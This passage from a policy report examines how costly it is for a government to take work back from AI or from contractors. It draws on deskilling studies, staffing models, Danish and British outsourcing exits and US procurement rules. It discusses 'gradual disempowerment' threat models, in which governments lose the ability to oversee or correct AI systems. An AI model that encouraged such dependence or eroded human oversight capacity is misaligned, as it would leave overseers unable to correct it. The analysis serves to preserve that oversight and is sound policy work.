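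A fall of about a fifth in three months is alarming if AI caused it. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. The review found no other study that directly measured how clinicians' skills changed after they had used AI.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

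| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is removed. The Norwegian design is more relevant to the cost of reversal because the researchers measured what doctors could do after the AI had been removed.

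It doesn't rule out a loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of 17 months of practice between the first and last stages, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

Doctors in both countries also kept doing colonoscopies throughout. The AI highlighted spots on the screen, but the doctor still moved the camera and looked for growths. If AI decides cases outright, the caseworker gets no practice, and neither study shows how fast the caseworker's skill would fade.

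The evidence is stronger for people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Only one group could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

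The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need for checking an AI's work. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so experience evidently did not make up for skipping the practice.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. The four programmers who let it do everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the difference in scores may reflect how curious they were rather than how they used the assistant.

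*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample. In one experiment, people solved 11 fraction problems with or without AI, then three more without it. The analysis included 585 people, all of whom had first passed a simple test. On the last three problems, the AI group got 71% right and the others 77%. Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% right, and those who had asked for hints got 76%.

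People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so part of this drop probably came from lost patience. Those who had asked for answers also skipped more problems. No participant's pay depended on correct answers, and a caseworker whose job depends on the result might try harder. But impatience would be a problem in casework too, because a complicated claim can take hours to work through.

Easy access to AI may make the problem worse. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. An agency that gives every trainee unlimited AI creates conditions like those in which help cost less.

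Ordinary performance figures would not reveal the loss. Yao (2026, *When the Scaffold Stays On*) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI while only one learns from it. Supervised contests in which AI is banned help to tell the two apart. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), workplace data on AI use cover the use of existing skills much better than the development of new ones, and do not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

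This suggests that, for the first few years, a government's experienced staff are a smaller worry than the fact that nobody is learning to replace them.

### A thousand caseworkers

How quickly an agency can take work back from AI depends heavily on how many skilled staff remain. Suppose an agency has 1,000 skilled caseworkers when AI takes over their cases, and each can train one other person a year. If the agency stops hiring and 10% of the caseworkers leave every year, 590 remain after five years. If each of them then trains one recruit, the agency has more than 1,000 skilled caseworkers again within a year.

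If the agency instead cuts its staff to 50 straight away, those 50 can train only 50 more in the first year. The total then rises to 200, 400 and 800, and passes 1,000 in the fifth year.

| What the agency does | Staff left | Years to rebuild | Years if half have lost the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops hiring for five years | 590 | 1 | 2 |
| Stops hiring for ten years | 349 | 2 | 3 |
| Stops hiring for 20 years | 122 | 4 | 5 |
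| Cuts staff at once to 50 | 50 | 5 | 6 |

The number of years needed to rebuild is the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 divided by the number of skilled staff left, rounded up, so each halving of the skilled staff adds a year. A hiring freeze alone would take about 28 years to reduce the skilled staff to 50, although in practice the remaining staff would age and retire faster.

The most important assumption is that the people who remain keep their skill. In the last column, half of them have lost it, which adds only one year. But if all of them have lost it, nobody can start the training, and the agency has to work out the job again from the law and its old files. Quite a few people could lose their skill after ten years of watching an AI decide claims, particularly if the rules have changed in the meantime.

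The example also optimistically assumes that the agency can find enough recruits, train them in a year and lose nobody during the rebuilding. If 10% of all staff left at the end of each year, the agency with 50 people would need six years. A probation officer in England and Wales can take 27 months to qualify, and at that speed five rounds of training would take more than 11 years.

But the agency may not need 1,000 people again. If it wanted caseworkers only for the hardest fifth of claims and left the rest to AI, the 50 could train enough colleagues in two years. Claimants would hardly notice the rebuilding if the AI could keep working during it, but otherwise the 50 would have to do the work of 1,000 while also training new colleagues.

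### How fast does unused expertise disappear?

A good estimate of how fast skills fade would improve this calculation a great deal. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers one. The paper models a government's capacity to question and change an AI's decisions:

*C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)*

*C(t)* is the government's capacity in year *t*, *D* is the share of decisions that it leaves to AI, and *U* is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 if it doesn't. A government that leaves every decision to AI therefore loses 8% of its capacity a year, or 17% if it also stops using what is left. At 17% a year, it would have 39% of its original capacity after five years.

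The 8% figure is poorly supported. Sahoo says it is consistent with British evidence that the prison service lost about 8% of its internal capability a year through privatisation, but the book cited is from 1989, three years before Britain's first privately run prison opened. For losses when people in important roles leave, the paper cites *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity*, which seems unlikely, from its title, to contain such evidence. The 9% figure is also poorly supported. It rests partly on a claim that people lose 10% to 20% of complex cognitive skills a month without practice, and the source cited for that claim is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

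The paper also confuses monthly and yearly rates. It reports that people's ability to correct an AI's decisions fell by 10% to 15% a month, but treats this as support for a loss of 10% to 15% a year. A loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% over a year.

A more basic flaw is that the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise. Sahoo tests loss rates from 2% to 15% and finds that capacity always drops below the point of no return, after 8 to 50 years. With this equation, delegation would eventually produce that result at any positive loss rate.

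Estimates for aircraft factories and shipyards differ widely, and nobody seems to have measured the rate for officials who have handed their work to AI. A government that used 8% in a business case would therefore be guessing, though the true figure could be close to that.

### Would a government still want the work back?

The difficulties discussed so far affect agencies that want to reverse, but the convenience of AI may also make officials less willing to try. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success". AI makes a service faster and cheaper, so the government uses more AI and employs fewer people. By the time a serious problem appears, the people who could have corrected it have gone. A contractor might encourage this dependence to protect its profits, but the dependence can also develop with an AI system that has no interests of its own.

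In a survey experiment, Wuttke and colleagues tested how 1,198 people in Britain react to this prospect. Each person read three short descriptions of how a government handles tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions officials did the work, and in others AI did it quickly and cheaply. Some of the AI descriptions added a warning about dependence, the difficulty of challenging decisions or the system's secrecy.

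Descriptions of AI without a warning raised trust in government by half a point, though people also felt slightly less in control. When the description included the warning about dependence, the feeling of having lost control rose to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.14 when the description had officials doing the work. About two thirds of people who read any of the warnings wanted the government to use less AI.

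This experiment measured attitudes, not what reversal would cost. In the tax example, people read that the government had laid off its experts and that a return to human checking was hardly possible, so dependence was irreversible by assumption. They also read that the AI had made errors nobody could explain. Some of the reaction may have been to those errors, which would worry people even if the government could switch the system off at any time.

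Dependence may be less obvious inside an agency than it was to the people in the survey. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that officials come to rely on AI because approving a polished draft is much easier than checking the records behind it. Suppose a proper check takes 40 minutes and one draft in 100 contains a serious error. An official who checked every draft would spend about 67 hours for each serious error found, and a manager with a backlog would probably prefer that the official skip the checks.

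Niu also finds that countries with more capable and more digital governments have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, and suggests that these governments' failures stay hidden. The finding is weak evidence of hidden failures, because capable governments may have fewer failures to record.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, a state would have less reason to listen to its citizens, including when they asked for the work back. This would be true even if no AI sought power or broke any rules. Competition would make reversal harder still, since a country that went back to slower human work would fall behind its rivals.

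The same loss could happen on a smaller scale inside an agency. Caseworkers can object to an unlawful instruction, leak it or go on strike, and ministers know this. Spinellis notes that an AI agent often will not hesitate, raise an ethical concern or notice that a formally correct instruction is absurd.

Two good objections to the larger argument are that democratic governments need votes, whoever processes the tax returns, and that the opposition can campaign against an unpopular AI system. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that elections might continue but matter less, because systems that voters and politicians no longer understood would make the real choices. That could happen, but only if courts, journalists and opposition parties failed along with the agencies.

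AI could also help people resist. It can read a benefit decision, find the legal mistake and write the appeal for the many claimants who can't afford a lawyer. If AI systems reliably do what their users ask, citizens will have capable help as well as the government. How much this helps them depends on whether they can use models as good as the government's and whether anyone with authority reads the appeals.

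People can also lose a skill without losing control. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) points out that most people can no longer calculate with logarithm tables, and hardly anyone is worse off. Yao thinks people need to keep other abilities, such as setting goals, asking for reasons, challenging decisions and refusing to go on. On this view, a government could let AI do the casework permanently as long as enough people could still judge the results. But Yao adds that refusing only helps if people can do something afterwards, which may mean rebuilding the practice they gave up.

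The record of outsourcing gives some reason to expect the incentive to persist. American local governments also depended on their contractors, yet they often took services back when they were dissatisfied. If AI keeps improving, governments may be dissatisfied less often, which would make reversals rarer but also less necessary.

The claim that reliance removes the incentive to reverse delegation is fairly weak for a single agency in a working democracy, because voters, courts and legislators can demand a change even if the agency's managers are content. It is more plausible for a whole economy that depends on AI, where voters, courts and legislators would depend on it too. We can't learn much about that case from experience with payroll systems and probation contracts.

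## What can a government do in advance to make reversal cheaper?

Most measures that make reversal cheaper have to be in place years before a government wants to take a function back. A government gets the best terms on them while several companies are competing for its contract, and it then has to keep them. HMRC instead gave up several contractual rights in return for savings.

| Measure | Costs it mainly lowers | What the government pays for it |
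|---|---|---|
| Retained expertise | Rebuilding, concessions | Salaries of people who know some of what the supplier knows |
| Ownership of code, data and documentation | Exit payments, rebuilding | A higher contract price, and time to check what it receives |
| Exit plans and break clauses | Exit payments, lost service | Planning time, and a higher price for the supplier's risk |
| Shorter and smaller contracts | Concessions | More competitions, and the work of fitting the parts together |
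| Part of the work in-house | Rebuilding, lost service | Some economies of scale |
| Trials without the supplier | Lost service | Slower work during the trial |

### Expertise and ownership

Retained expertise matters most because the other measures depend on it. A department that owns its code but employs nobody who can read it still has to ask the supplier what the code does. Brookings' *Learning from IT contracting mistakes in the public sector* recommends that every agency have dedicated staff to check contractors' work. A government that wants to take a function back also needs staff who could do some of that work.

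Such specialists may pay for themselves even if the government never takes the service back. Suppose that 20 of them cost £1.6 million a year and reduce the cost of taking the service back from £150 million to £100 million. If the government will need the service for another ten years, the £50 million difference is equivalent to about £6 million a year at a discount rate of 3.5%. The most the supplier can charge before the government would save money by leaving therefore falls by about £6 million a year.

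Sasse and colleagues argue that a public body with weak commercial skills will probably find it easier and cheaper to learn to run a service than to learn to manage a contract for it. That is plausible for waste collection, but a body that can't manage an IT contract may also struggle to run the IT itself.

Ownership means having the data in a usable format, the right to reuse code written for the government, and documentation that another team could work from. The first two are fairly easy to write into a contract. Documentation is harder, but a government could test it by paying another company, perhaps once a year, to install and run the system from the files the supplier handed over.

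### Preparing to leave

Sasse and colleagues advise public bodies to start planning at least two years before they take a service back, and earlier if it is large or complex. They need this time to learn how the service works, recruit senior managers and order equipment. A break clause lets a government leave a contract early, but it doesn't supply the knowledge, managers or equipment to run the service. The council that used its six-month break clause without preparing compared the decision to Britain's formal notice that it would leave the EU, because it then had to negotiate under a deadline.

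The Danish city of Aarhus wants every software purchase to come with an exit plan that explains how the city could change supplier without large costs, according to PA Consulting's *Cases på digital suverænitet* (2026), a set of case studies on digital independence. The programme was due to start only in 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the plans are any good.

A government can also make leaving easier by staying on good terms with the supplier, which knows more about the service than anyone else. One council told Sasse and colleagues that it had taken over road maintenance smoothly only because it kept a strong relationship with the contractor throughout. Such a relationship is harder to keep if the government ends the contract early.

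Shorter contracts let a government hold competitions more often, and smaller ones limit how much each supplier controls. But someone has to make the parts work together. The US government divided HealthCare.gov, its health insurance website, among more than 50 contractors and subcontractors. Brookings attributes the site's failure at launch to unfinished work that nobody could integrate. A department that splits up a contract therefore needs more in-house expertise than one that hires a single main contractor.

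### Doing some of the work

Splitting the work with a contractor, as Warner and Hefetz suggest, also gives the government staff who can train others. After residents complained, the London council Hammersmith and Fulham set up its own team in 2018 to do some of its housing repairs alongside private contractors. In Staffordshire's joint venture for roads, the council's share of the work rose from 10% to 40%, according to one official. Both arrangements suggest that sharing the work is practical, but Sasse and colleagues give no figures for how much it would reduce the cost of taking all the work back.

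There is even less evidence for trials of running without the supplier. In such a trial, government staff might handle 200 real cases on their own and record how long each case took, what they got wrong and what information they lacked. If they failed with two years left on the contract, the government could use that time to hire and train people before it needed them.

### Britain's public interest test

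From April 2027, the public interest test will require central government bodies to consider some of these questions before they buy most services worth more than £1 million. The test is optional for councils and NHS trusts. It covers IT, and *Insourcing and the Public Interest Test* gives the example of a digital project that a department could split into building the system and running its helpdesk, with a separate test for each.

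*PPN 024* requires departments to consider whether their own staff could do the work before they award a contract. It exempts most contracts awarded without competition, but not those where the department argues that competition is impossible for technical reasons. HMRC has used this kind of argument to keep Capgemini, and would have to consider its own staff first for a similar award after April 2027.

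The test has gaps, however. It covers new contracts but apparently not additions to existing ones, so it probably would not have applied to the £107 million that HMRC added to Capgemini's contract in 2025. It also exempts projects that have completed their first business case by April 2027, which may include the contract HMRC plans for its old systems from July 2027.

The guidance is most useful when a department finds that it should run a service itself but lacks the people to do so. It suggests building up the skills during the next contract and considering a shorter initial term, even if that raises the price. Bodies that spend at least £100 million a year on contracts must also publish five-year plans for the services they might take back and the skills they would need. Five years is well above the minimum that Sasse and colleagues recommend.

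No department has to report results until July 2027. The Cabinet Office plans to apply the test to cleaning, security and other building services at 83 government buildings (*Ambition to end era of ‘outsourcing by default’*, 2026). Even if that goes well, it will provide little evidence about IT.

### How Danish municipalities left a supplier they had owned

Denmark's municipalities used several of these measures together. Their association, KL, sold the IT company KMD in 2009. At the time, KMD was the only supplier of the systems that calculated sick pay, housing support, pensions and several other benefits. The municipalities had also relied on KMD's election system since 1976, according to a notice on TED, the EU's website for public tenders.

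When KL sold KMD, it made the buyer accept a nine-year transition agreement, described in the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Beskrivelse af Transitionsaftale for kommunernes kritiske it-løsninger ved salg af KMD*. KMD kept ownership of the systems, but for at least five years its list prices could not rise faster than they had before. It could not close a system until an alternative existed. It had to document the systems well enough for another company to take them over. If KMD seriously broke the agreement, KL could obtain a licence and choose the company that would do so. The municipalities had all rights to their data. KMD also had to provide 12,000 hours of work a year on standard connections that competitors could use. KL could demand all this because it was selling the company. An ordinary customer would have had less bargaining power.

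KL used half the proceeds to start KOMBIT, a company to buy replacements jointly for all 98 municipalities. In *KOMBIT* (2011), a company profile, its management admits that it underestimated the work and that some municipalities doubted it could replace KMD. KMD tried to keep its customers, and in 2012 the competition authority examined whether it had abused a dominant position by urging municipalities to sign with it instead of holding tenders (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The IT-company KMD's strategy to urge municipalities to sign it-contracts with KMD* (2012)).

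KMD also won some of the contracts to replace its own systems, and fell behind on shared software that other new systems needed. KOMBIT (2017) told mayors that it had reached a settlement worth nearly 500 million kroner. KMD would pay 100 million kroner in compensation and extend the expiring price limits until its last monopoly system closed. The limits were worth up to 300 million kroner over the next few years, so the protections KL obtained in 2009 were still saving money eight years later. But only KMD could do the technical work of moving municipalities off its old systems, and KOMBIT had to negotiate penalties in case KMD was late again.

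The new sick-pay system, also built by KMD, was due in March 2018 but didn't reach all 98 municipalities until June 2020. A pilot in seven of them had gone fairly well, but by October the system had 234 registered errors, and a few people and companies had been paid twice or not at all (KOMBIT's *Orientering ang. kommunernes ibrugtagning af Kommunernes Sygedagpengesystem* (2020)). KMD had too few people to correct errors and answer questions. KOMBIT and KL expected the system to make the work up to 40% more efficient, but had advised municipalities not to take those savings until it had run stably for at least six months. The same advice would have helped Canada before it cut its pay advisers.

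PA Consulting reports that the joint exit cut licence costs for the systems concerned by 25%, meeting the original target. That figure excludes the cost of the transition and of KOMBIT's staff, who now number about 230. The transition was also slow, and eleven years after the sale the municipalities were still waiting for their new cash-benefit system.

The exit did not end their dependence on suppliers, because KOMBIT bought the new systems in such large pieces that it became dependent on other companies. KOMBIT has the right to reuse code written specially for it, and it now plans to divide its systems into smaller parts and buy the platform they run on separately. KL's *Genudbud af støttesystemerne og fælles platform*, a plan for the next round of tenders, also aims to preserve KOMBIT's skill at running tenders, so that later changes of supplier are quicker and cheaper.

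By acting together, 98 municipalities could share the cost of replacements that few could have afforded alone. But a faulty system affects all of them at once.

### What American rules ask of AI suppliers

The main US rules on buying AI are in M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It warns agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew or extend them.

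Agencies must have procedures for setting licence terms that avoid lock-in and for keeping access, for as long as necessary, to whatever they need to run and monitor the AI. Suppliers may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without its consent. Where practical, agencies should test a product in realistic conditions before buying it, partly to look for signs of lock-in. These rules should lower exit payments and some of the cost of rebuilding.

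But the memorandum excludes national security systems, and replacing Claude was hardest on the military's classified networks. It also excludes common commercial products that contain some AI, and AI that a contractor uses without the agency's request. An agency could come to depend on AI that it never knowingly bought, although the memorandum tells agencies to consider requiring contractors to disclose such use.

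OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added a requirement that agencies update their policies by March 2026 so that contracts for language models include terms on political neutrality and accuracy. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Agencies must also ask suppliers for information about their models, which could help them compare replacements. But ExecutiveGov reports that agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. An agency that buys a closed model therefore can't expect to keep running it after the supplier leaves.

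In April 2026 OMB told agencies to buy more commercial products, according to SmallGovCon's *OMB Continues Push for Commercial Products and Services* (2026). This could make reversal easier, because a standard product usually has more competitors than a custom one, or harder, because the agency is less likely to own the code.

### What an agency would have to add

These rules mostly concern what the agency gets from its supplier. To replace the AI quickly or return the work to people, the agency also needs things it has to produce itself.

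A government can prepare a set of test cases. An agency might choose 2,000 past claims, including rare ones, and have experienced staff agree on the right answer to each. If that takes two hours of staff time per claim at £40 an hour, it costs £160,000. The agency can then test any new model in a day. It should update the answers whenever the law changes and keep them secret from suppliers, who could otherwise train their models to pass.

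The government also needs its own log of decisions, recording the facts, the rule applied, the model version and the reasons given. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws a comparison with American administrative law, where judges often know less about a subject than the agency they are reviewing. They can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than an excuse invented afterwards. Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI. An AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, so a log can't prove that the AI reasoned properly. But new caseworkers could still check those reasons against the law and learn how the agency had applied its rules.

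An agency forced to change suppliers could do so faster if it had already connected and approved a second model. It should regularly run some real cases through that model, because a backup that nobody uses may fail when the agency needs it.

Finally, some staff should keep deciding a share of cases by hand, before they see the AI's answer, since the evidence on skill loss suggests that people learn much less when AI does the work for them. The agency should choose most of these cases at random, so that staff practise on ordinary claims as well as difficult ones. Comparing their decisions with the AI's would also reveal errors by staff and by the AI.

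### Is the insurance worth its price?

An obvious objection is that all this wastes money if the government never has to reverse. Insurance is worth buying on average if:

*yearly cost of the insurance < yearly chance of a forced reversal × money the insurance would then save*

A government can keep a second AI model ready in case the first suddenly becomes unavailable. Suppose AI does the work of 1,000 caseworkers for £5 million a year, and disruption would cost £60 million a year in delays, errors and temporary help. Running 2% of cases through a second model would cost £100,000 a year, and keeping it connected and tested would cost another £400,000. If the agency lost the first model, it could then switch in one month instead of six and save £25 million. The second model is therefore worth paying for if the chance of suddenly losing the first is above 2% a year. That seems likely, given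 that some American agencies had to stop using Claude within days in 2026.

Keeping caseworkers is more expensive. Suppose each costs £50,000 a year and can train one other person a year. An agency that kept nobody would first need two years to work out the job and train 50 people.

| Caseworkers kept | Cost per year | Years to rebuild to 1,000 | Saved in a forced return to people | Yearly chance at which it pays |
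|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 7 | – | – |
| 50 | £2.5m | 5 | £120m | 2.1% |
| 100 | £5m | 4 | £180m | 2.8% |
| 200 | £10m | 3 | £240m | 4.2% |

Keeping the first 50 caseworkers is the best value. Keeping another 50 saves only one more year, so it is worth the cost only if the chance of reversal is above 4.2%.

Nobody knows how likely a government is to be forced to take work back from AI. American local governments take back nearly 6% of their contracted services a year, but usually by choice. A court ruling or a failure that rules out every available model is probably much rarer. Even a 2.1% annual chance adds up to about one in five over ten years, which is high for such an event. On these figures, a government that kept caseworkers purely as insurance could well be wasting its money.

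But the 50 caseworkers are useful every year. If they found errors worth £1.5 million a year, their net cost would fall to £1 million, and they would be worth keeping even if the chance were only 0.8%. The case for keeping such staff is even stronger in a tax or pension system, where a year of disruption could cost far more than £60 million.

The objection is right for less important work. If a year of disruption cost only £10 million, the chance of disruption would have to be at least 12.5% a year to justify keeping 50 caseworkers just as insurance. An agency that uses AI to summarise meetings can rely on being able to buy another model instead of keeping caseworkers. Agencies with similar work could also share a team and a set of test cases, as the Danish municipalities shared KOMBIT, although a shared team could not rebuild every agency's staff at the same time.
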